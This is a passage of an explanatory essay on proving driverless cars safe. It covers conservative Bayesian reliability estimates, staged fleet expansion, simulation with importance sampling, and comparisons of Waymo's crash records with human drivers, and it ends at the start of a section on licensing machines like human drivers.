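If *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for *n* hours without failing has only even odds of running for another *n* hours without failing. Its chance of running for another 10*n* hours is one in eleven.

After *n* hours without a failure, a rate far above one failure per *n* hours is unlikely, but a rate close to it is still quite plausible. At exactly one failure per *n* hours, the system would survive another *n* hours only 37% of the time. At a tenth of that rate, it would survive 90% of the time. Averaging over all possible rates, each weighted by how probable it makes the failure-free record, gives exactly a 50% chance of surviving another *n* hours.

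This is consistent with the 95% confidence that comes from 300 million miles without a fatal crash. That confidence concerns a limit of three fatal crashes in 300 million miles, and a fleet can easily be below the limit and still have one. Kalra and Paddock's 95% means that a fleet at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular fleet is safe, which nobody can calculate without stating what they believed before the test.

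The amount of testing needed depends heavily on that starting belief. The airliner standard implies reliability on the scale of a billion hours. To have even odds that a system will survive that long, an observer with no other knowledge would have to see it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also consider a tester who wants even odds of surviving a million hours but can run the system for only a thousand. They conclude that this tester must essentially believe the system is that reliable before testing starts.

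### Adding prior confidence

An assurance case can provide grounds for such a belief. Let *p* be the probability, judged before the test, that the system has no fault that could cause the kind of failure in question. Let *q* be the probability that it fails on each demand if it does have such a fault. The probability of surviving *n* demands is then:

P(survive *n*) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Rushby uses this formula to explain how aircraft certification can work. A system without faults survives any number of demands, so the first term stays at *p* however large *n* becomes. The second term covers a faulty system that has not yet failed, and it shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of surviving the fleet's whole life is therefore at least 90%. That is still too low for aircraft, because a regulator who approved ten types on this basis should expect one of them to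 be faulty. Rushby therefore wants the second term to contribute too, which requires learning about *q* from failure-free operation.

Nobody knows *q*, and a convenient guess could make the result far too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), assessors avoid guessing by stating only what they can justify, here the value of *p*, and calculating with whatever assumption about *q* gives the worst result. The most damaging fault is rare enough to have escaped the test but common enough to appear later. When *p* is 0.9 and the coming exposure is ten times the tested one, this fault has a 78% chance of staying hidden during the test and an 8% chance of staying hidden afterward. Even if every possible fault were of this kind, the system would have a 93% chance of surviving the coming exposure.

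*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this worst-case method to fleets of vehicles. The figures in the last two columns below use this method, while the "no prior" column uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

| Future exposure compared with the test | Chance of survival, no prior | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
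| The same | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 10 times | 9% | 60% | 93% |
| 100 times | 1% | 52% | just over 90% |

Most of the jump from 9% to 93% comes from the prior confidence. With *p* = 0.9, the chance of survival could never have been below 90%, and the test added three points. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in a future much longer than the record has to come mainly from prior belief. If the assurance case was too optimistic and *p* should have been 0.5, the true chance of surviving ten times the exposure may be as low as 60%, and the clean test would not have revealed the mistake.

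### Prior confidence in a car that sometimes fails

For a driverless car, *p* would be the probability that its software will never cause a fatal crash. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be very confident of this for cars sold to millions of people and driven on ordinary roads. One fatal crash caused by the software would reduce *p* to zero by proving the software faulty.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced perfection with a very low failure rate and allowed for failures during the test. In their main example, assessors begin road testing with some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and want to end with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The example uses the same human death rate as Kalra and Paddock. If the assessors' initial confidence is 90%, they need 69 million miles without a death, about a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's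 275 million. If it is 10%, they need 476 million.

The worst case for this calculation is a car that has missed its goal but is only just more dangerous than a human driver. Such a car would have about a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance would roughly halve the assessors' doubt, from 10% to 5%. The 100 cars would take about three years to drive those miles.

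In the same formula, the assessors' initial confidence that the car has met its safety goal affects the required distance more than the goal itself does. With 50% confidence, the requirement is 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's, so the prior saves much driving only when the assessors already think the car has probably met its goal. If they are 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, instead of 100 times, the distance rises only from 69 million to 76 million miles. However, no amount of clean driving supports a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessors have no stated reason to think the car is any better than that.

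A death during the test greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose that the target is about 4 deaths per billion miles and one person dies. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, assessors who use CBI and began 90% confident that the car had met its goal now need 3.9 billion miles. A Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start needs only 1.15 billion. CBI needs more because, in its worst case, a car that has met its goal kills someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles, so a death is overwhelming evidence that the car has not met its goal. Nobody can measure the 10¹⁵ figure, which Zhao and colleagues chose as an illustration. With 10¹², the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

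Vague records can also make the method less conservative. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a runtime monitor that decides when to override a car's planned maneuver. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. Suppose it fails once after a long run without failures. If the log shows only that a failure occurred, assessors can regain 95% confidence after enough further decisions without a failure.

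If the log also gives the type of failure, the same assessors may never regain their confidence. They have set a lower limit on the overall failure rate but not on the rate for each type. In the worst case, then, a good monitor almost never fails in this way, so the failure is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. The assessors can regain confidence if they have evidence for a separate lower limit on each type. They thus reach a more favorable verdict when they have less information, even though they assume the worst at every step. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) had already warned that naive attempts at caution can lead to optimism. Companies should therefore record the type of each failure, especially if they intend to rely on the totals.

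CBI also lets assessors count some of the old evidence after a change, rather than all or none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and now has to drive there in summer. The assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios already recorded, the winter evidence raises confidence that the car meets the target from 84% to 90%. The car and its software stay the same throughout, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier extensions of CBI that cover changes to the car, but these also start from an assumption, such as that the new version is probably an improvement.

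### Bootstrapping

A test and ten times as much operation after it still cover only a small part of a fleet's lifetime. Bootstrapping covers the rest in stages, using each period of safe operation to justify a longer or wider one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) illustrates this with the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights. No flight-test program could justify confidence in that many. But when a new aircraft type enters service, regulators need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet.

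In Bloomfield and Rushby's round-number example, a system may need to run safely for a billion hours over its lifetime but for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year. If exposure then grows tenfold at each stage, the fleet reaches a billion hours in five stages.

With *p* = 0.9, the total risk over all stages can never exceed 10%, the probability that the system was faulty to begin with. Each stage has a worst-case risk of about 7%. Compounding that over five stages gives about 30%, which is too high because each stage's 7% is calculated for a different hidden fault, one just rare enough to have escaped notice until then.

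The faster a fleet grows, the sooner it exceeds the amount of operation that its past record supports. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles on a restricted site, such as a mine, that run for two years without a mishap. With a prior of 0.92, the operators can be 95% confident of avoiding mishaps for five times as much further operation, which would take the five vehicles ten years. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet completes the same amount of operation in only ten months. Starting with three new vehicles a month for the first year keeps this period above 15 months. The operators can therefore choose a growth rate based on how much warning they want before reaching the limit.

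For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues offer only a cautious approximation for early tests. They start with 80% confidence that the car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometers and accept a 10% risk of a mishap in each period. One car could drive for a month, then three cars, then nine. If none had a mishap, the nine could continue for just over four months. The approximation holds for a total of about a million kilometers, so it can justify a pilot program but not a commercial fleet.

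Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, he accepts it when justified prior confidence supports it, but points out that early users still face a greater estimated risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that this is ethically sound as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. They compare this position to the British principle that operators must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Safe operation then lowers the estimated risk further.

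For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby's reply holds only if someone sets a limit on the risk in the first period and checks that the fleet meets it. With *p* = 0.9, 10,000 hours of testing and a first year of 100,000 hours, the worst-case risk of 7% for that year comes to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the failure is a fatal crash, this is more than twice the rate for human drivers. With *p* = 0.95, it is about the same as the human rate. A prior that sounds high can therefore leave the first passengers, and everyone else on the road, with a risk that many people would reject. Testing for ten times as long before the first stage, with the first year unchanged, would reduce this risk considerably. A clean crash record can also be luck, so it would be safer to expand only if the safety case has held up too, for example if its performance indicators have shown few violations.

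Bootstrapping also assumes that each period passes without a failure. When an aircraft has an incident, investigators look for the cause, and the regulator can order a correction or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad fixes still applies, because repairs may improve safety on average even if a particular repair makes the system much less safe, and passengers in the next stage depend on that particular repair.

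### Where the prior confidence could come from

The learned software gives little basis for strong prior confidence. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. Such results help assessors decide how low a failure rate could plausibly be, but they give no reason to believe that a particular car has reached that rate.

Zhao and colleagues instead propose simple backups that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. This is the strongest proposal available, but like emergency brakes, such backups prevent only some collisions. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can estimate how effective a monitor is without considering the car it is in. The main software determines which dangerous situations the monitor has to handle, so updating that software can change the success rate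 of an unchanged monitor.

A developer's track record is another possible source of prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. An observer with no other information should put the probability that the next use succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 0.9, the developer would need eight earlier products, all similar to the new one and known to have met the same extreme standard, and no maker of driverless cars has a record like that.

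That leaves expert judgment about all the evidence together. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews like those American nuclear regulators have used to obtain probabilities when data were scarce. Such interviews reduce some biases and let others inspect the reasoning, but they do not uncover a correct value of *p*. If reasonable experts give different values, the assessors should repeat the calculation with each. In Zhao and colleagues' example, lowering confidence from 90% to 50% would add about 200 million miles.

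Zhao and colleagues say that justifying strong enough prior beliefs for driverless cars is an unsolved problem. Their method is more useful when a higher failure rate is acceptable, such as for a vehicle that inspects an offshore rig. If the operator will accept one failure per 1,000 miles and is already 90% confident that the vehicle achieves one per 10,000, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 under RAND's method.

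## Can simulation, or vehicles already in service, supply the missing evidence?

A simulated car can drive a billion miles without endangering anyone, so simulation could cover distances that no test fleet can. The results apply to the real car only if the simulated streets contain the same dangers as real ones, and about as often. Cars already in service encounter those dangers on real streets, but gathering evidence this way exposes the public to the risk.

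### Scenarios and the long tail

Developers collect scenarios, which are short situations such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and run the software through many simulated versions of each one, varying the speed, distance and light. They rarely simulate long stretches of ordinary driving.

The first difficulty is the number of scenarios. In one fairly small dataset that Rushby cites, 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, and the other half required 5,287. On average, each of the 26 common scenarios accounted for about 2% of the accidents, and each of the rare ones for less than 0.01%. Engineers call the rare ones the "long tail". A car that handled only the 26 common scenarios perfectly would prevent half of the accidents. To prevent 90%, it would also have to handle scenarios that make up four-fifths of the accidents in the tail.

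Rushby asks whether developers could test against general models instead of a list of situations. A model might cover any vehicle-sized object moving in any direction at up to 40 miles per hour. It would have included the towed pickup in Phoenix even if nobody had thought of tow trucks. Testers could still run only a sample of the situations it covers.

Records of human accidents are also an imperfect source of scenarios, because driverless cars have different accidents. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless cars' crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. Jang used a language model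 to classify the crash reports, and the turning result depends more on the model's accuracy than the single-vehicle result, which other data in the reports support well. Scenarios drawn from human accidents therefore concentrate on some mistakes that driverless cars rarely make and may omit mistakes that only driverless cars make.

### Making rare dangers common

Testers can simulate far fewer trips if they make dangerous events more frequent than in real life and then correct the results. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 10,000, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per million trips. To estimate this rate to within about 20%, testers need to see roughly 100 crashes.

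| | Ordinary simulation | With oversampling |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Trips with a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Trips needed for 100 crashes | 100 million | 20,000 |

The crash rate in the second column is far too high, so the testers give each crash a weight. The weight is the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their frequency in the test:

weight = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

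estimated crash rate = 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 per million trips

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Here it gives the correct answer with 5,000 times fewer trips.

The estimated crash rate depends on the assumed frequency of cut-ins. If cut-ins happen on three trips in 10,000 rather than the assumed one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations with the same assumption will repeat the error.

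The method also saves effort only for the danger that the testers chose. Suppose the car has a second flaw that causes a crash on one in a million trips without a cut-in, which doubles the true rate to two per million. The test contains only 10,000 such trips, so it has a 99% chance of missing the flaw and giving an estimate of half the true rate. If the flaw appears, that single crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 per million, 50 times the true rate.

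In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues used recorded driving to train the simulated drivers around a car to choose critical moments for dangerous maneuvers. They weighted the results to keep the estimated crash rate accurate. Crashes are so rare that most driving data is of little use for this training, so the team removed the uneventful stretches. They then drove a real car on test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing with dangerous events at their natural frequency. However, it looked for dangerous maneuvers by other drivers in ordinary traffic, and the speed-up does not help with hazards that the simulator cannot produce.

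### What a simulator leaves out

The simplest simulators replay recorded traffic. If new software brakes where the old software did not, the replay becomes unrealistic because the car behind does not respond. Testers therefore need simulated drivers that react, and these are only as realistic as the available models of human behavior.

Testers can check a simulator by running the same scenario in it and on a track, or by comparing its near misses with those on real streets. Agreement on common events gives only limited reassurance about rare ones, because the real data contain too few rare events to compare.

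Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the cars do not make those drivers' mistakes. But the study included only crashes that human drivers had, so it could count the crashes that the software would prevent but not those it would add.

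In an essay on his SRI International page, Rushby proposes testing how a driverless car's software perceives its surroundings separately from how it drives. The software uses sensor data to build a model of the lanes, vehicles and people around the car. In a simulator, testers know where everything is, so they can check that model for errors. They could then obscure the lane markings little by little until the model went wrong. Checking the model would also expose a car that misjudged a pedestrian's position and missed her only by luck, which a test that counted collisions would miss. Rushby describes his ideas as highly speculative, and this one works only if the simulated sensor data resemble real data closely enough.

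Some newer simulators use generative world models, which are programs trained on driving video to produce new footage of how a scene might unfold. The British company Wayve presented one called GAIA-2 in 2025. Its users can specify the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. Such a model can also combine familiar things in ways no engineer thought to request, so it might show a pickup facing backwards behind a tow truck. But a model trained only on European roads is much less likely to reproduce the movements of a kangaroo.

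Developers who found the towed pickup this way would still have to decide whether the scene was realistic or a flaw in the footage. They also would not know how often such a scene occurs in Phoenix, so they could not give it a weight. A generative simulator can therefore turn some unknown unknowns into known hazards, but it cannot by itself give a failure rate for them.

### Counting surprises

Developers can estimate how many hazards remain unseen without knowing what they are. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War. Applied to cars, it requires a fleet to log every surprise, meaning a situation that its developers had not foreseen, and to sort the surprises into kinds. The estimate is:

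rate of new kinds per mile = number of kinds seen exactly once / miles driven

If nearly every kind in the log has appeared many times, few common ones are likely to be missing. If most have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared yet.

If 1,000 kinds of unforeseen situation each occur once per billion miles, together they occur once per million miles. After 10 million miles, a fleet will have met about ten of them, nearly all just once, and the formula will correctly predict about one new kind per million miles. If the developers fix all ten, they will remove only 1% of the danger. After 271 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo's cars had covered by mid-2026, the fleet would still have met fewer than a quarter of the 1,000.

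The estimate measures how often new surprises occur, not how much harm they do. It also depends on sorting encounters carefully. Two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. A log that counted these as separate encounters would record towed pickups as a kind of hazard seen twice, which would lower the estimate of what was still unseen, although the fleet had met only one such truck. A hazard that a car passes safely by luck may also go unnoticed and never be logged.

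When this calculation uses simulator data, it estimates only how many surprises remain to be found in the simulator. Testers may stop finding new ones there while many remain on real streets. Estimating that number requires data from real driving.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the longest published record of driverless operation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to figures it published in September 2026. About 92 million of these miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles, with the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

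Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same counties, excluding freeways, using police reports and official mileage. It gives more weight to human driving in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts usually have higher crash rates. Roughly a third of human injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo increases the human injury rate to compensate. Its count for its own cars includes any crash in which someone alleges an injury, whoever was at fault.

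| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

(The counts follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals follow from the counts and treat the human rate as exact.)

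Comparisons like this can go badly wrong if they confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate corresponds to the second figure, because it counts every crash that involves one of the fleet's cars. Nationally, police reported 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing a fleet with the number of crashes instead of the number of crashed vehicles would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it was.

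Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Newer data follow the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type by June 2026, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes.

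Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers. Driverless car companies have had to report many minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not report to the police. The team therefore read the federal crash reports from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 159 of 736 crashes.

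Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. The Waymo rate is therefore 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For nonfatal injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

Fifty million miles were too few to show whether Waymo's cars have more or fewer of some rarer types of crash than human drivers. The cars had three collisions with cyclists that met the team's standard, which gives a rate slightly above the human one, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69 times the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had counted nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

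There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes and fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. It is not yet established that they have fewer fatal crashes. Waymo does not report these separately because it says it has too few miles for a significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate in their data, about 22 fatal-crash involvements per billion miles, would average only 1.1 over that distance and have a one-in-three chance of having none.

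The same human rate implies about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes in the most severe category, which includes any fatal crash for which the company obtained a police report. If all three were fatal, the total would still be below six, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The distance is also a little short of the 300 million miles that the failure-free rule requires.

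### Is the comparison fair?

The title of Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) sums up one objection, that an average including drunk and reckless drivers is too easy to beat. Waymo replies that it measures its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either average or careful drivers, but add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". A careful driver would need to have about 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver to match Waymo's cars.

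Insurance claims allow a partial test against a better group of drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. Better vehicles therefore account for very little of the difference, though the drivers of recent models still include drunk and distracted people.

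Waymo may also have chosen easier roads, but the evidence is mixed. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. But a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, and its cars drive mainly in dense districts where human drivers crash often.

The adjustment for location makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, because their figure covers a much wider region that includes Oakland and makes no correction for unreported crashes. The combination of the two sources least favorable to Waymo compares the company's own count of all alleged injuries with the lower human rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of 0.67 is then 47% below the human rate, compared with 90% under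 Waymo's benchmark. For all cities together, the reduction is 55%. Waymo's rate is therefore lower than the human rate with either benchmark, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which one is used.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found that among the more severe crashes of driverless cars, 44% of those with an occupied car caused an injury, compared with 14% of those with an empty car and 66% for human drivers. Empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash. Waymo points out that its counts include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it. The airbag figures show the same 82% reduction as the injury figures, which is fairly good evidence that empty cars don't account for the reduction.

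Another possibility is that the cars avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them. Jang found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equal by definition. On its own, this could reflect abrupt braking. However, Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. The interval for that result just includes no difference, so it does not prove an improvement, but it gives no sign that Waymo's cars are rear-ended more often.

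### Whose data, and which car?

Waymo supplies both the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. A company would find it hard to conceal a crash with serious injuries, but much easier to describe it favorably. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate omissions. In 2024 the agency announced a consent order with Cruise, which had not fully reported the crash in which its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

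Jang's study shows how this can affect research. Data on which parts of the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. Given the companies' written accounts of these crashes, the language model classified the car as the striking vehicle in only seven, though it was instructed to rely only on the points of contact. Jang used the contact data for the main results instead. Waymo does publish a list of the crashes it counts, so others can repeat its calculations and challenge its classifications.

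The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. Waymo correctly replies that most of the miles are recent (more than 80% date from after 2024) and that dividing them by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. But the record is an average over past versions, and three serious crashes are too few to show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before it.

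Waymo's crash rates also measure the cars and their remote staff together, because a car in a confusing situation can request information from a person elsewhere. The company credits this remote assistance with helping it expand safely, and says an independent audit found its arrangements in line with industry practice. If the company later had each person help many more cars, its past record would be weaker evidence for the new arrangement.

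### Other operators

Cruise ran the other large driverless service in San Francisco until October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early records from the city, covering about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The comparison covers few miles, and most of the crashes in such records are minor.

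Teoh and colleagues later counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were, or might have been, serious enough to report to the police. They judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. They could not calculate a comparable crash rate because Cruise did not publish the mileage they needed. The other companies in their data, including Zoox, did not publish it either. A good record for Waymo is therefore little help in judging a competitor with different software, sensors and procedures.

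Regulators could fix much of this by requiring every company to report its mileage by month and city, as Teoh and colleagues recommend. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the federal system is currently not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. The researchers consider it unsustainable to keep reading crash reports one by one as fleets grow.

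### Evidence that arrives after the decision

None of these miles could have justified the initial decision to let the cars onto the streets. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for Phoenix, people would average about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, and even a fleet with three times that rate would probably have had none.

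Evidence is similarly scarce in new cities. In 2024 Waymo's driverless cars covered 555,000 miles in Austin and had two crashes that met the IIHS standard, a rate 3% above that of human drivers. Two crashes are too few to rule out that the fleet was much safer than human drivers, or considerably more dangerous. By June 2026 the cars had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark, but that figure was not available when the launch was approved.

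Before the public launch, Waymo had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and its own safety case. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) draws on 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. Operators often took over before a possible collision, so the company simulated what would have happened if they had not. According to Waymo, the data were enough to detect moderate to large differences in how often minor collisions happened. They provided little evidence about severe collisions, which are far rarer.

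Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, then uses its crash record to check that process. Teoh and colleagues note that studies of the program at different stages found crash rates 64%, 55% and 68% below those of human drivers. This consistency gives some reason to trust the process that approved each version, and so to start with more confidence in the next one.

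That confidence is strongest for versions and places similar to those already in the record. Waymo's published comparisons all exclude freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a separate analysis. The comparisons therefore provide no crash rate for freeways, from which California barred Waymo's cars in November 2026.

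## Could a machine be examined and licensed like a human driver or pilot?

A new fleet has no crash record in public service for an authority to check before approving it. The authority could instead give the car a driving test. States license new drivers after a short drive with an examiner, and don't require them to first drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

### Why a short test is enough for people

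Most American driving tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and driving skill, according to Sivak and Schoettle's *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2015), a University of Michigan white paper. No state checks whether an applicant can recognize a downed power line or a flooded road, "presumably because all humans are skilled in that area."

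The test is also a weak filter. According to figures in the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025), 97% of teenagers pass within two attempts, yet nearly a third of newly licensed drivers crash in their first year. When almost everyone passes, those who pass can be only slightly safer as a group than all applicants. For example, if 70% of applicants would avoid a crash in their first year, at most 72% of those who pass would, even if everyone who failed would have crashed.

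Tests of judgment may predict more. In a trial with 1,512 teenage learners in Washington State, each 10% improvement on questions about rear-end hazards was associated with a 20% lower likelihood of being classified as high-risk. The National Academies suggest making room in the exam for an "independent drive", in which the examiner could watch applicants make their own decisions in traffic.

Licensing works well enough for human drivers because the road test is only one part of the process. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists the other parts: a minimum age, supervised instruction, mandatory insurance, an official who briefly watches how the applicant behaves, and long experience of how human abilities develop. The examiner can therefore test a few skills and assume ordinary judgment.

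### From people to machines

Written out in full, the argument for giving machines the same license is:

1. A person who passes a short test of eyesight, rules and skill gets a license.
2. This is reasonable because people who pass can usually cope with situations outside the test.
3. A machine can pass the same test.
4. A machine that passes can therefore usually cope with situations outside the test.
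5. The machine should get a license too.

The argument fails at step 4 because the tested skills are a sign of the untested ones in people but not in machines.

The San Francisco crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian is a counterexample. According to Bauranov's *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026), the software did not detect her underneath the car and began to pull over. Pulling over after a collision is usually correct, and an examiner would probably have given the car credit for it. But a human driver who had just run someone over would have realized that she had to be somewhere nearby, and would very likely have kept the car stopped.

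Aviation offers a similar case. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland dissertation, analyzes flight tests of an autonomous system doing a pilot's task. The system could do the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgment.

These two cases show that passing a test is not enough to infer that a machine will cope with situations outside it. Two cases are too few to show that machines generally fail in such situations, and Waymo's cars have coped with a great many that nobody had listed.

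### The case for a machine's driving test

Sivak and Schoettle favor a licensing test anyway, and they want it to cover skills that human tests leave out, such as recognizing a flooded road. Some of their reasons reflect the prototypes of 2015, which struggled in rain and snow and sometimes drifted across the centerline on curves. Others still hold. Manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so competence varies among machines as it does among people. In rare cases a car will also have to choose between two crashes, and its choice should match what society expects.

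Examiners would have to decide what counts as correct driving. Missy Cummings, a former navy pilot who ran a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, points out in Duke Today (2018) that people cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist room, but a car that followed the rules strictly would not. By 2015, developers were already programming cars to cut corners and edge into intersections, because strict obedience made them awkward in traffic. Sivak and Schoettle ask whether a car would pass by obeying the law or by disobeying it. An examiner can use discretion with a teenager, but a standard test for machines must define the correct behavior in advance.

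Sivak and Schoettle are more skeptical about graduated licenses, which let young people drive under supervision, then alone with restrictions, and finally without them. Graduated licenses work because practice in easy conditions prepares people for harder ones. A self-driving car gains nothing comparable, so a year of daytime driving will not help if its sensors work poorly at night.

They make an exception for a manufacturer that chooses to limit its cars. A car that can handle everything except darkness and snow could take a test that leaves out those conditions and receive a provisional license that excludes them. It would get a full license once the manufacturer upgraded it and the new version passed an unrestricted test.

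This reasoning is right about a fixed version of the software. Companies can also train new versions on more driving data, sometimes with large gains. Mcity's *Self-driving cars* (2026), from a test center at the University of Michigan, reports a 90% improvement in one vehicle's safety performance after researchers made better use of simulated near misses in training. But the new version then has to pass. An authority might also widen a license after a clean record in easy conditions, because the record counts as evidence even if the car has learned nothing from it.

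### "Being 16"

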